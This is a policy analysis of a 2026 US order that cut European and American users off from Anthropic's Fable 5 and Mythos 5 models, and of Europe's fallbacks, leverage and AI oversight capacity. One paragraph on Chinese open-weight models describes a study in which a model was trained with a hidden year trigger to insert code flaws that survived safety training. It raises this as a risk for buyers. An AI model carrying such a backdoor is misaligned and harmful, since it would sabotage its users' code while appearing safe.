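| July and August | yes | yes | yes | no |
| From September | yes | yes | yes | yes, for testing |

Americans and Europeans lost access to Fable 5 at the same time and regained it at the same time. But selected Americans regained access to Mythos 5, the model that matters most for defending computer networks, more than two months before ENISA could use it.

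### The legal grounds

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Such letters take effect without a public rule or a comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often uses them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never before used one to shut out every foreigner.

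According to Mayer Brown, the department relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

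The department had never treated access to a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 remotely never receives its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House had also passed a bill in January to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it didn't have that power.

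Treating the model itself as controlled technology was also new. An export rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, extended controls to model weights but not to the models themselves. American export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter doesn't identify any such item.

The provision on military intelligence fits the facts a little better, since a model that finds unknown software flaws would interest Russian or Chinese spies. But the rule is about particular countries, and the department used it to require licences for people elsewhere, such as a dentist in Denmark.

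If the department's reading is right, its power may go well beyond AI models. Mayer Brown warns that the department could apply the same reasoning to other cloud products, especially security tools that could help an attacker. European companies rent most of their cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so they would have more to lose from such a move than from losing one model.

The courts haven't settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. The company argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling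 appears to have followed. American courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, so the department may be able to use the same legal theory again without a judge having ruled on it.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon suggests that judges could rule either way. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation and wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A European company that lost access might win in court, but it would need another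 model long before the ruling.

### What Europeans lost, and what they kept

Fable 5 was the strongest model Anthropic had ever put on general sale, and the company said hundreds of millions of people had access to it. But it had been out for only three days. Few companies could have rebuilt their work around it in that time, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also stayed available.

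The episode therefore says little about what a cut-off would cost once companies depended on a model, or if it covered every American model.

ENISA wasn't using Mythos 5 yet, so Europe had less to lose and mainly lost time. Euronews (2026) reported in early July that ENISA had gained restricted access, but this probably referred to Anthropic's offer, because the Commission didn't confirm until 10 September that the agency had access and was testing the model. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, so a long delay is not inevitable.

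ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider told Techzine that the British institute does not have Mythos 5.1 either.

The slow negotiations probably set Europe's defenders back more than the export order did. At METR's current rate, the length of software tasks AI can manage grows by about 13% in 19 days and by about 160% in five months. Those tasks aren't a direct measure of hacking ability, but a security agency five months behind has a much bigger problem than one three weeks behind. The order added to the delay by interrupting the talks. The rest came from Anthropic's caution, which is understandable with a model like this, and the EU's need to agree on secure arrangements.

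### The Action Plan and its blueprint

The Commission responded on 7 July with an *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026). It warned that Europe, without its own models, chips and data, would remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others could "suddenly switch off". The plan's main answer is the blueprint for access to restricted models, which the Commission and ENISA are supposed to finish by the end of 2026.

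The blueprint is meant to include criteria for who should get access, security conditions, and a faster way to handle requests from eligible organisations. The Commission also wants developers to tell Europeans early about any restricted programmes they plan. Early notice would be useful, because Anthropic had already chosen its partners by the time the public heard of Mythos.

But the blueprint will put no new obligations on developers, so a company can ignore it. It also covers only cybersecurity. Its contingency measures deal with the loss of models with advanced cyber abilities, so they would not help a carmaker that designs parts with Fable 5. Joint procurement could help such users, because the Commission has general use in mind for it, but so far the Commission has promised only to explore the idea with member states.

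ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also preparing a secure platform on which power companies, public authorities and others can test AI on simulated networks. Participants have to arrange and pay for their own access to a model, so the platform will help them use a model well but won't get them one.

According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA were still working on the blueprint in September. It doesn't appear to have come out by early December, less than a month before the deadline. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) worries that developers could end up with different access processes for Europe and the United States. The G7 discussed a common "trusted partners" scheme in June but had announced nothing concrete by July.

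Such a blueprint probably couldn't have kept Fable 5 running on the night of 12 June. European guidance doesn't bind the US Commerce Department, and a list of contingency measures is of little use without a substitute model.

The blueprint might have helped two weeks later, when Washington exempted its trusted partners. If the EU had already had a list of vetted hospitals, grid operators and security agencies, Anthropic could have asked for them to be exempted too. The government might still have refused, but it would have found it harder to exclude Europeans just because nobody had vetted them. The Commission should therefore probably agree on the list with Washington as well as with the AI companies.

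Other parts of the plan don't need anyone's permission. The Commission wants critical companies to install security fixes faster, and it wants ENISA to match volunteer-run software projects with organisations that can help maintain them. It cites an estimate that 98% of codebases contain such open-source software. AI currently finds flaws faster than people can fix them, so a hospital that installs a fix within a day instead of a month is safer, whichever model found the flaw. EU spending on AI-powered cybersecurity will total about €200 million by the end of the current budget, which is not much for a problem the Commission calls urgent.

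### What Europe could use instead

The best substitute depends on who has cut off what. In June, the easiest one was another American model, because the order covered only one company. GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker than Fable 5, but a customer could switch to it in an afternoon if its software allowed that. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, which showed that a second American supplier is only partial protection, because Washington can slow down both at once.

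| Fallback | Capability lost | Who could take it away | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another American company's best model | often little | Washington or the provider | the same policy may hit both suppliers |
| Older American models | roughly one generation | Washington or the provider | attackers may have newer ones |
| Chinese open-weight models | several months of progress | nobody, once downloaded | hidden behaviour that is hard to detect |
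| Mistral's Large 4 | large, except in coding | nobody, once downloaded | attackers may have much better models |

While arguing that the order was unnecessary, Anthropic tested whether older models could find the flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all could. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of the flaws.

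Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the flaws were minor. The result doesn't show that Kimi can replace Mythos, because, as Anthropic stressed, the technique hadn't unlocked any of the abilities that make Mythos special. But a lot of defensive work consists of finding ordinary flaws in ordinary software. CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* reports that ENISA has also concluded that existing models can give comparable results when skilled security experts use them. Small hospitals, though, rarely employ such experts, so they need the better model more than large banks do.

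Chinese open-weight models are the strongest fallback that Washington can't cut off, though Kimi K2.7 was only about as capable as an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. The Commission's Action Plan repeatedly recommends open models for cyber defence without mentioning that the best ones then available were Chinese.

A downloaded model can't send anything to Beijing by itself. The danger comes from letting it act, for example by reading email, changing code or using the internet. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has done anything similar, but a buyer would find it hard to rule out. Running Kimi on a machine with no internet connection would reduce the risk.

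Mistral's models avoid this worry, but they are considerably less capable. In June, before Large 4 existed, a European who insisted on a European model would have had to use Mistral's much weaker Medium 3.5 and give up most of what Fable 5 could do. Large 4 is now a real option for coding and many routine tasks, but still a poor one for a security agency.

Both kinds of open-weight model also need hardware. Large 4 has a trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Just holding them in memory takes eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, and a large organisation would need many more to serve all its staff. If thousands of European companies looked for such chips in the same week, most wouldn't find any. An organisation that wants this fallback therefore has to rent or buy the capacity beforehand. It also has to check that its software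 works with the substitute model.

### A mistake or a precedent?

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on the night it arrived, and a good deal of evidence supports that. The flaws were minor, and weaker models could find them. The government reversed the order in less than three weeks. It also contradicted the administration's policy of getting other countries to use American AI. Washington has since let companies sell considerably stronger models abroad. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, is available through all three big American cloud companies and costs less than its predecessor.

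Others thought the order was aimed at Anthropic itself. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and some of his advisers had publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for marketing its product as a weapon and then being surprised when the government believed it. If either explanation is right, Europeans could protect themselves fairly well by using several American suppliers.

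Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in *America can switch off the world's AI* (Euronews, 2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". That seems to overstate American intentions, since nothing in the order was aimed at Europe and Americans lost Fable 5 too. It is more plausible as a warning about what the American government can do. Officials needed only one private letter, gave no notice, and chose to end the order before any court had ruled on it.

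They also got Anthropic to promise the government more early access to its models, more information and more computing power for joint research. The company had been working with officials for months and might have offered much of this anyway, but officials who want concessions from an AI company now know a quick way to get its attention.

The release of GPT-5.6 may be the more important precedent. There was no public order to challenge, and the delay was short enough that few people outside the industry noticed. Yet it followed a pattern that could easily become routine, in which the government sees a model first, approved partners get it next, and everyone else waits. Many people who worry about dangerous models would consider this sensible, and Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. But Washington would decide who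 counts as a partner, which is a problem for Europe.

On this evidence, Europeans should expect more delays in getting the newest models, especially those that are good at hacking, and perhaps another sudden interruption of a few weeks. A long, deliberate cut-off of all American models is much less likely, because it would deprive American companies of a large market, push customers toward Chinese models, and anger allies that Washington still needs.

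The next interruption could be harder to reverse, though. In June, Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for Americans too, which gave them a reason to complain and, in Legion's case, to sue. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and few people in Washington would notice.

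## What leverage Europe has

If American AI companies learn to cut off only their foreign users, European governments will need their own way to make a cut-off damaging for the US government. The two main candidates are ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print nearly all advanced AI chips, and access to the EU's market of about 450 million people. Negele and colleagues consider both valuable in theory but hard to use in practice, and events in 2026 mostly support this view.

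### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and has them made by TSMC in Taiwan, which produces roughly 90% of the most advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. South Korean companies lead in making this memory. TSMC and the memory makers buy their factory equipment from a few companies, mainly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

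Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, are the hardest equipment to replace. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, while its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. A laser from the German company Trumpf produces the EUV light by hitting tiny droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so extremely smooth mirrors from another German company, Zeiss, guide it through a vacuum.

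ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build them and failed. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, according to Negele and colleagues. Advanced AI chips need EUV, and they know of only one partial exception, Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Europe has nothing comparable elsewhere in the AI value chain. The Science Talk's *Europe's AI Value Chain Position* (2026) describes a Commission-funded study in which Europe has less than 5% of the cloud and chip markets but 80–90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. The 80–90% figure probably refers to lithography alone, since American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment.

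### How American pressure shaped Dutch controls

The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports before, but only in ways Washington wanted. In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, his government withdrew the licence for an EUV machine bound for China, as Casteels (2026) recounts in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. In 2023 it also restricted some DUV machines. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV system to China. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told its executives this summer that one might have got there, the company replied that it could remotely account for every installed machine.

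Many in Congress want to go further. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

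In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put ASML's at-risk sales at up to $9 billion. That is probably close to all of the company's sales in China for 2026. China accounted for about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to around 20% in 2026.

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes a softened MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a White House official under President Biden, said the softened act would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress is on track to pass the bill within days.

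The bill tests how much influence ASML gives Europe. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) argued in May that American controls on lithography work only with Dutch cooperation, so Washington has to take Dutch views into account. Dutch ministers have lobbied against the bill since at least June, when they visited Washington twice in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned to return on 9 December.

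The bill's text became milder, but the Dutch may not deserve the credit. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had also called the bill too broad. The Dutch government mostly made requests, and there is no public sign that it threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

### China's rival machines

ASML also gives Europe less leverage over China if China can make its own machines. In July a state-backed company in Shanghai began mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and two others were due to get the first ones this year. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the news. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had expected China to reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's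 *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

The forecast could still be right, because the Chinese target is only five machines a year, while ASML makes about 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). But even a few machines can help. Immersion DUV prints features of about 28 nanometres in one exposure, and chipmakers can reach the 7-nanometre class by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work.

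China is much further behind in EUV. In October, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's current machines use sources of around 500 watts, and a machine with a weaker source prints far fewer wafers an hour. A Chinese company would also need to combine the source with mirrors and many other parts in a machine that works reliably all day. ASML's EUV monopoly will therefore probably last until at least 2030, which covers the period when some forecasters expect the fastest AI progress.

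### Four limits on using ASML

ASML has to obey American law as well as Dutch law. Its San Diego division, which grew out of the American company Cymer, develops and builds the light source for its machines. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the US government can also require licences for goods made abroad if they depend on certain American technology. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying TSMC, the US government could stop light sources from leaving San Diego, and ASML couldn't finish new EUV machines for anyone. European customers couldn't make up for the lost sales, since they provided less than 1% of ASML's revenue in 2025.

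Europe's dependence on American protection is a bigger problem. The United States keeps tens of thousands of troops in Europe, and its nuclear weapons deter Russia from attacking NATO members. It also supplies intelligence and air-defence missiles that Europeans can't quickly replace. In March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it toward peace talks. Governments such as Poland's and Estonia's would consider the risk of similar pressure before supporting a chip embargo on the United States.

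Europe also depends on the United States for energy and computing. In 2025 the United States provided more than half of the EU's imports of liquefied natural gas, and the EU is phasing out what it still buys from Russia. American companies also run most of Europe's cloud services. Washington wouldn't have to threaten to cut any of this off, because European governments would already have the possibility in mind. Europe's rising defence spending should gradually make it less vulnerable, but not within the next few years.

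If Europe used ASML against China instead, Beijing could retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, because it feared that know-how was moving to China. Beijing responded by blocking exports of chips that Nexperia had made in Hamburg and sent to China for packaging. This alarmed European carmakers, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention after about seven weeks. Tighter controls would also give China another reason to fund its own chipmaking machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned of this, though the company has an interest in keeping its Chinese customers.

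Finally, Europe can't use ASML as leverage without the Dutch government, which decides on the company's export licences. A Dutch cabinet would risk the country's most valuable company to restore Europe's access to an AI model, while other countries would benefit without taking on much of the risk. They could promise compensation, but the EU has no ready arrangement for it. Bruegel thinks full EU control would be difficult because national intelligence services hold the necessary information. It suggests that governments keep the final decision but share information and consult each other first, as they already do when screening foreign investments. That would make a joint response easier to organise, but any government could still refuse to take part.

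### What access to the single market is worth

The EU controls trade policy itself, so it can act more easily through its market than through ASML. It has often traded access to that market for concessions. Switzerland had to accept the free movement of people to get partial access for its goods and airlines. In the revised trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, the EU won the right to suspend trade benefits if a partner seriously violates its climate commitments. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU similarly ask for guarantees about frontier models or compute in return for market access.

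But Switzerland needs the EU far more than the United States does. The EU was the United States' largest partner in goods trade in 2024, with trade worth $976 billion, yet this gave it only limited bargaining power in 2025. The EU prepared retaliation against American exports worth €93 billion, then accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports without retaliating, partly because governments feared losing American support for Ukraine.

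As part of that deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. Washington promised only to try to make such exports easier once Europe tightened its technology security, and promised nothing about access to models. The EU could have bargained for guaranteed access but apparently didn't.

Its market gives the EU more influence over some AI companies than others. In 2024, Alphabet earned 29% of its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta earned 23% in Europe. Most of this came from advertising, so both could lose a lot even if they sold no AI in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable figures. If OpenAI's sales were spread around the world in proportion to GDP, the EU, with 17% of world GDP, would account for about $8.5 billion a year.

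While chips are scarce, OpenAI could offset some of that loss by selling the freed capacity elsewhere. Europe's leverage should grow if the supply of chips catches up with demand, because developers will then need more customers to pay for increasingly expensive training runs.

The EU also has trouble staying united. The American export rule of January 2025, which was never enforced, would have limited how many advanced AI chips most EU members could import, while exempting the rest, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. The rule showed how easily Washington could treat members of the single market differently, and governments that keep their access have less reason to fight for those that lose it.

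### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's strongest legal tool against economic pressure is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on imports and exports, restrictions on services and investment, exclusion from public tenders, or the suspension of intellectual property rights. The response has to be proportionate to the harm.

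The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide, by qualified majority, whether coercion has taken place. If the Council finds that it has, the Commission tries to negotiate, and normally has up to six months to decide whether to respond. The process can take about a year, though governments that agree can move faster. The EU doesn't appear to have used this process yet.

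The instrument wouldn't have covered the order against Anthropic in June. The order inconvenienced Europeans, but it wasn't legally coercion because Washington wasn't trying to change European policy. The EU would have a much stronger case if the American government offered to restore access to a model in exchange for Europe dropping a digital tax or weakening the AI Act. But a government that wanted to pressure Europe could cite national security publicly and make its demands in private.

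No single country can veto a response, but four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block one. Several governments have strong reasons to hesitate. Ireland gets much of its corporate tax from American companies, and German carmakers sell a lot in the United States.

### If Washington withdrew a model tomorrow

If the US government ordered OpenAI to withdraw its best model from everyone in the EU while Americans kept it, OpenAI would immediately start losing European revenue. The loss would be perhaps $23 million a day on the estimate above if customers left altogether, and smaller if they switched to OpenAI's older models. Either way, OpenAI would have a reason to lobby for its European customers even before any government retaliated.

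| Time | What Europe could start | Probable effect on the United States | Cost to Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | The Dutch government holds back ASML export licences | Little effect on AI chip supply for months | Up to €127 million a day in delayed ASML sales |
| A month | The Dutch government bans ASML from servicing machines abroad; governments pause purchases of American AI and cloud services | Chip production starts to suffer; some lost contracts | Up to €3.8 billion in ASML sales, fewer chips for Europe, and probably American retaliation |
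| A year | The EU uses the Anti-Coercion Instrument, for example to put a 10% charge on American digital services | Lower sales for companies with many European customers | Up to €10 billion a year in higher prices on €100 billion of services |

The ASML figures come from its record third quarter, when it sold €11.7 billion worth of machines and services (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). They assume the Dutch government stopped all of ASML's sales. Stopping only deliveries to the United States would cost less, but it would hardly affect Nvidia, because most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan.

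Holding back new EUV machines would work slowly, because a factory needs months to install one and start making chips with it, and its existing machines would keep running. A ban on maintenance would work faster, because the machines need constant attention from ASML's engineers. But the Dutch government might need emergency legislation to impose one, and the ban would hurt Taiwan, which hadn't withdrawn anything. Fewer AI chips would also make it harder for Europe to run whatever models it still had.

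A charge on digital services would be easier to control and reverse. But many European companies would pay it themselves, since they can't quickly leave their American cloud providers. The EU could start with public tenders, where governments can choose other suppliers as contracts expire. That would cause less damage in Europe but also put less pressure on Washington.

None of these measures would get the model back in the first weeks, when Europeans would need it most. By the time the Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect, the withdrawn model might be badly out of date, and the dispute would be about its successors.

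### Does the leverage deter, bargain or merely delay?

Europe's leverage is more useful for preventing a long cut-off than for ending a short one. In January 2026, President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. EU leaders openly discussed using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and American share prices fell. Trump dropped the threat within days. It is hard to know how much the European reaction mattered, since NATO's secretary-general had also offered him a way out. But an American president considering withdrawing every frontier model from Europe for months would have to expect losses for American companies, a trade fight and perhaps a shortage of chips.

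The threat is less credible when the withdrawal is short, affects one model or has a plausible security reason. Few governments would risk their defence or billions in trade over three weeks without Fable 5. The US government knows this, so Europe's leverage probably can't prevent interruptions like the one in June, or the longer waits for models that are good at hacking.

As a bargaining tool, Europe's leverage works best before a crisis and when Europe asks for something the United States can easily grant. Washington would lose little by giving Europe notice of restrictions or adding vetted Europeans to its trusted partners. In return, Europe can offer things Washington wants, such as closer cooperation on export controls. There is room for such a deal because the two sides still have no strategic AI partnership, as Giambertoni (2026) notes in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence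 Calculus*.

Europe also has to be able to refuse a bad offer. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the idea that Europe should pay almost any price for frontier models. Her objection has merit even if access is as valuable as its advocates believe, because a buyer who will accept any terms tends to get poor ones. This is another reason to fund a fallback model, which would make it easier for Europe to refuse.

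The best thing Europe can offer the United States may be Dutch help in keeping advanced chipmaking tools out of China. Europe could ask for guaranteed access to American models in return, although China might retaliate and ASML would lose sales. But if the MATCH Act passes, the United States will be able to impose many of those restrictions on its own and will have much less reason to trade model access for Dutch help.

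## Whether European governments can see what is coming and act on it

European governments should know what American models can do, and how soon better ones will arrive, before they trade Dutch export controls for access to them. They need the same knowledge to plan data centres, protect hospitals or negotiate a treaty. Negele and colleagues use the term "strategic awareness" for a government's ability to follow frontier AI closely enough to judge what is coming and what it means. In late 2025 they found that continental Europe had much less of it than Britain. They also thought this would be easier to fix than Europe's other weaknesses, because the experts already exist and governments only have to hire them. The AI Office's experience suggests that hiring them is difficult.

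### Who is watching the frontier

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | INESIA (France) | Germany, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Commission department | Part of the science ministry | Group of existing institutes | Units in ministries and agencies |
| Money | €46 million at the start | £100 million at the start, then £240 million and £120 million | – | – |
| Staff | over 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit (2026) | about 250, 90 of them technical (August 2025) | – | – |
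| Pay | about $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed | above normal civil-service rates | – | – |
| Legal power over frontier developers | yes | no | no | no |
| National security work | no | yes | yes | yes, in separate agencies |
| Access to unreleased models | no general right | yes, if the developer agrees | – | – |

The British government founded its institute in 2023 as a "start-up in government", free from many civil-service rules on hiring and pay. Within three months it had a team of leading researchers. The government pledged another £240 million in 2025 and £120 million in October 2026, along with £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's three sums total about €520 million, or 11 times the AI Office's starting budget. This comparison overstates the gap, because the AI Office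 has grown since 2024 and must now cost more to run.

In late 2025 the institute and the rest of the science ministry had at least 300 people working on AI policy and strategic awareness. The foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the Cabinet Office also had their own AI units. One team at the institute tracks warning signs and writes briefs for senior decision-makers.

The AI Security Institute recently found that the best open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister can use this gap to estimate how long hospitals have between the first closed model that can break into their systems and an open-weight one that any criminal can download.

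France created INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, by putting existing institutes under a common name. The national security secretariat and the economy ministry supervise it jointly. This was quicker than founding a new body, but critics say INESIA lacks the British institute's stable budget and flexibility, and that its members may compete with each other or withhold information.

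Germany had no such institute in late 2025. AI specialists worked in the Chancellery, five ministries and agencies such as the Federal Office for Information Security, but no unit brought their knowledge together. The National Security Council that the government set up in the Chancellery in 2025 could discuss a warning about AI, but it has no laboratory to test whether the warning is right.

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to a June reply to Parliament reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36, probably because the two sources counted differently. On either count, the unit is less than half the size of the British institute's technical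 staff, and some of its members spend their time enforcing the AI Act.

### Why the AI Office hires slowly

In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU AI Office had only about 85 staff and needed more than 200 to implement the AI Act. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to at least 160, but the office had apparently still not reached that number by June 2026.

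No government can match the pay at the top AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute still hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The EU's rules probably explain much of why it has had more trouble hiring such people.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027. Applicants must be EU citizens and speak two EU languages. They register in a database, and when a post opens, the Commission may invite the best matches to take a multiple-choice test, which they must pass. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The Commission can cancel the posts if the next budget doesn't cover them. A good engineer with another offer has little reason to wait, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute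 told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were being processed.

The citizenship rule excludes Britons, Americans, Indians and Chinese, who make up most of the world's leading AI researchers. The British institute, by contrast, can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. The Commission is also under political pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubts that any formal quota exists, but the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, refers to a list of underrepresented countries.

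Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce until August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. In those 20 months, the length of software tasks that AI could manage doubled several times.

### Legal powers or a security mandate

Since August the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, but it has no mandate for defence or national security. If its evaluators found that a model could help an enemy jam air-defence radar, they could treat this as a systemic risk and ask the developer for better safeguards. The EU's 27 governments would have to work out what the finding meant for Europe's air forces, and many of them have nobody who could check it.

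The office may also find out late what a model can do. A developer has to notify the office within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's compute threshold, so the office should know that a large model is coming. But the act generally exempts testing before release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The British institute has the opposite problem. It can test models before release and discuss the results with the intelligence services, and it tested GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. But it has no legal right to any of this. A developer can refuse, delay or set conditions, and a government that wants continued access may hesitate to regulate the companies that provide it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

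The AI Office couldn't simply add the British approach to its own. Engineers tend to speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer, and lawyers will check what they write. A developer might show a worrying result that is still uncertain to an institute with no power to fine it, but give a regulator only what the law requires. Europe would therefore benefit from having both kinds of body, provided they can share what they learn.

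Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, calls access necessary but points out that developers would still decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Two honest developers could therefore report different abilities for the same model, because a model that fails to break into a network in ten attempts may succeed once in a thousand. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible but leave them to the companies. It would cost little and would also help outsiders without access to the laboratories.

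### The EU evaluators planned for 2027

The European Commission plans to support a European body that evaluates AI models, starting in 2027. According to the Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity, the body must cover cyber abilities and could also warn of dangers in areas such as biotechnology. It would test what models can do and whether developers' safeguards work, but would not certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

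The Code of Practice already requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators and give any reports to the AI Office. The new body would give them a European option. But developers could keep using METR or other evaluators they already know, and the new body might then see few unreleased models. The AI Office could help by commissioning the new body to carry out the Office's own evaluations.

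The Commission will use an open call to choose who sets up the body. If an independent organisation wins, it could presumably set its own salaries and hire a Briton or an Indian, which the AI Office can't do. It would also compete with the office for European specialists, a pool that Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer is very small. This shortage is a good reason to let the new body recruit worldwide.

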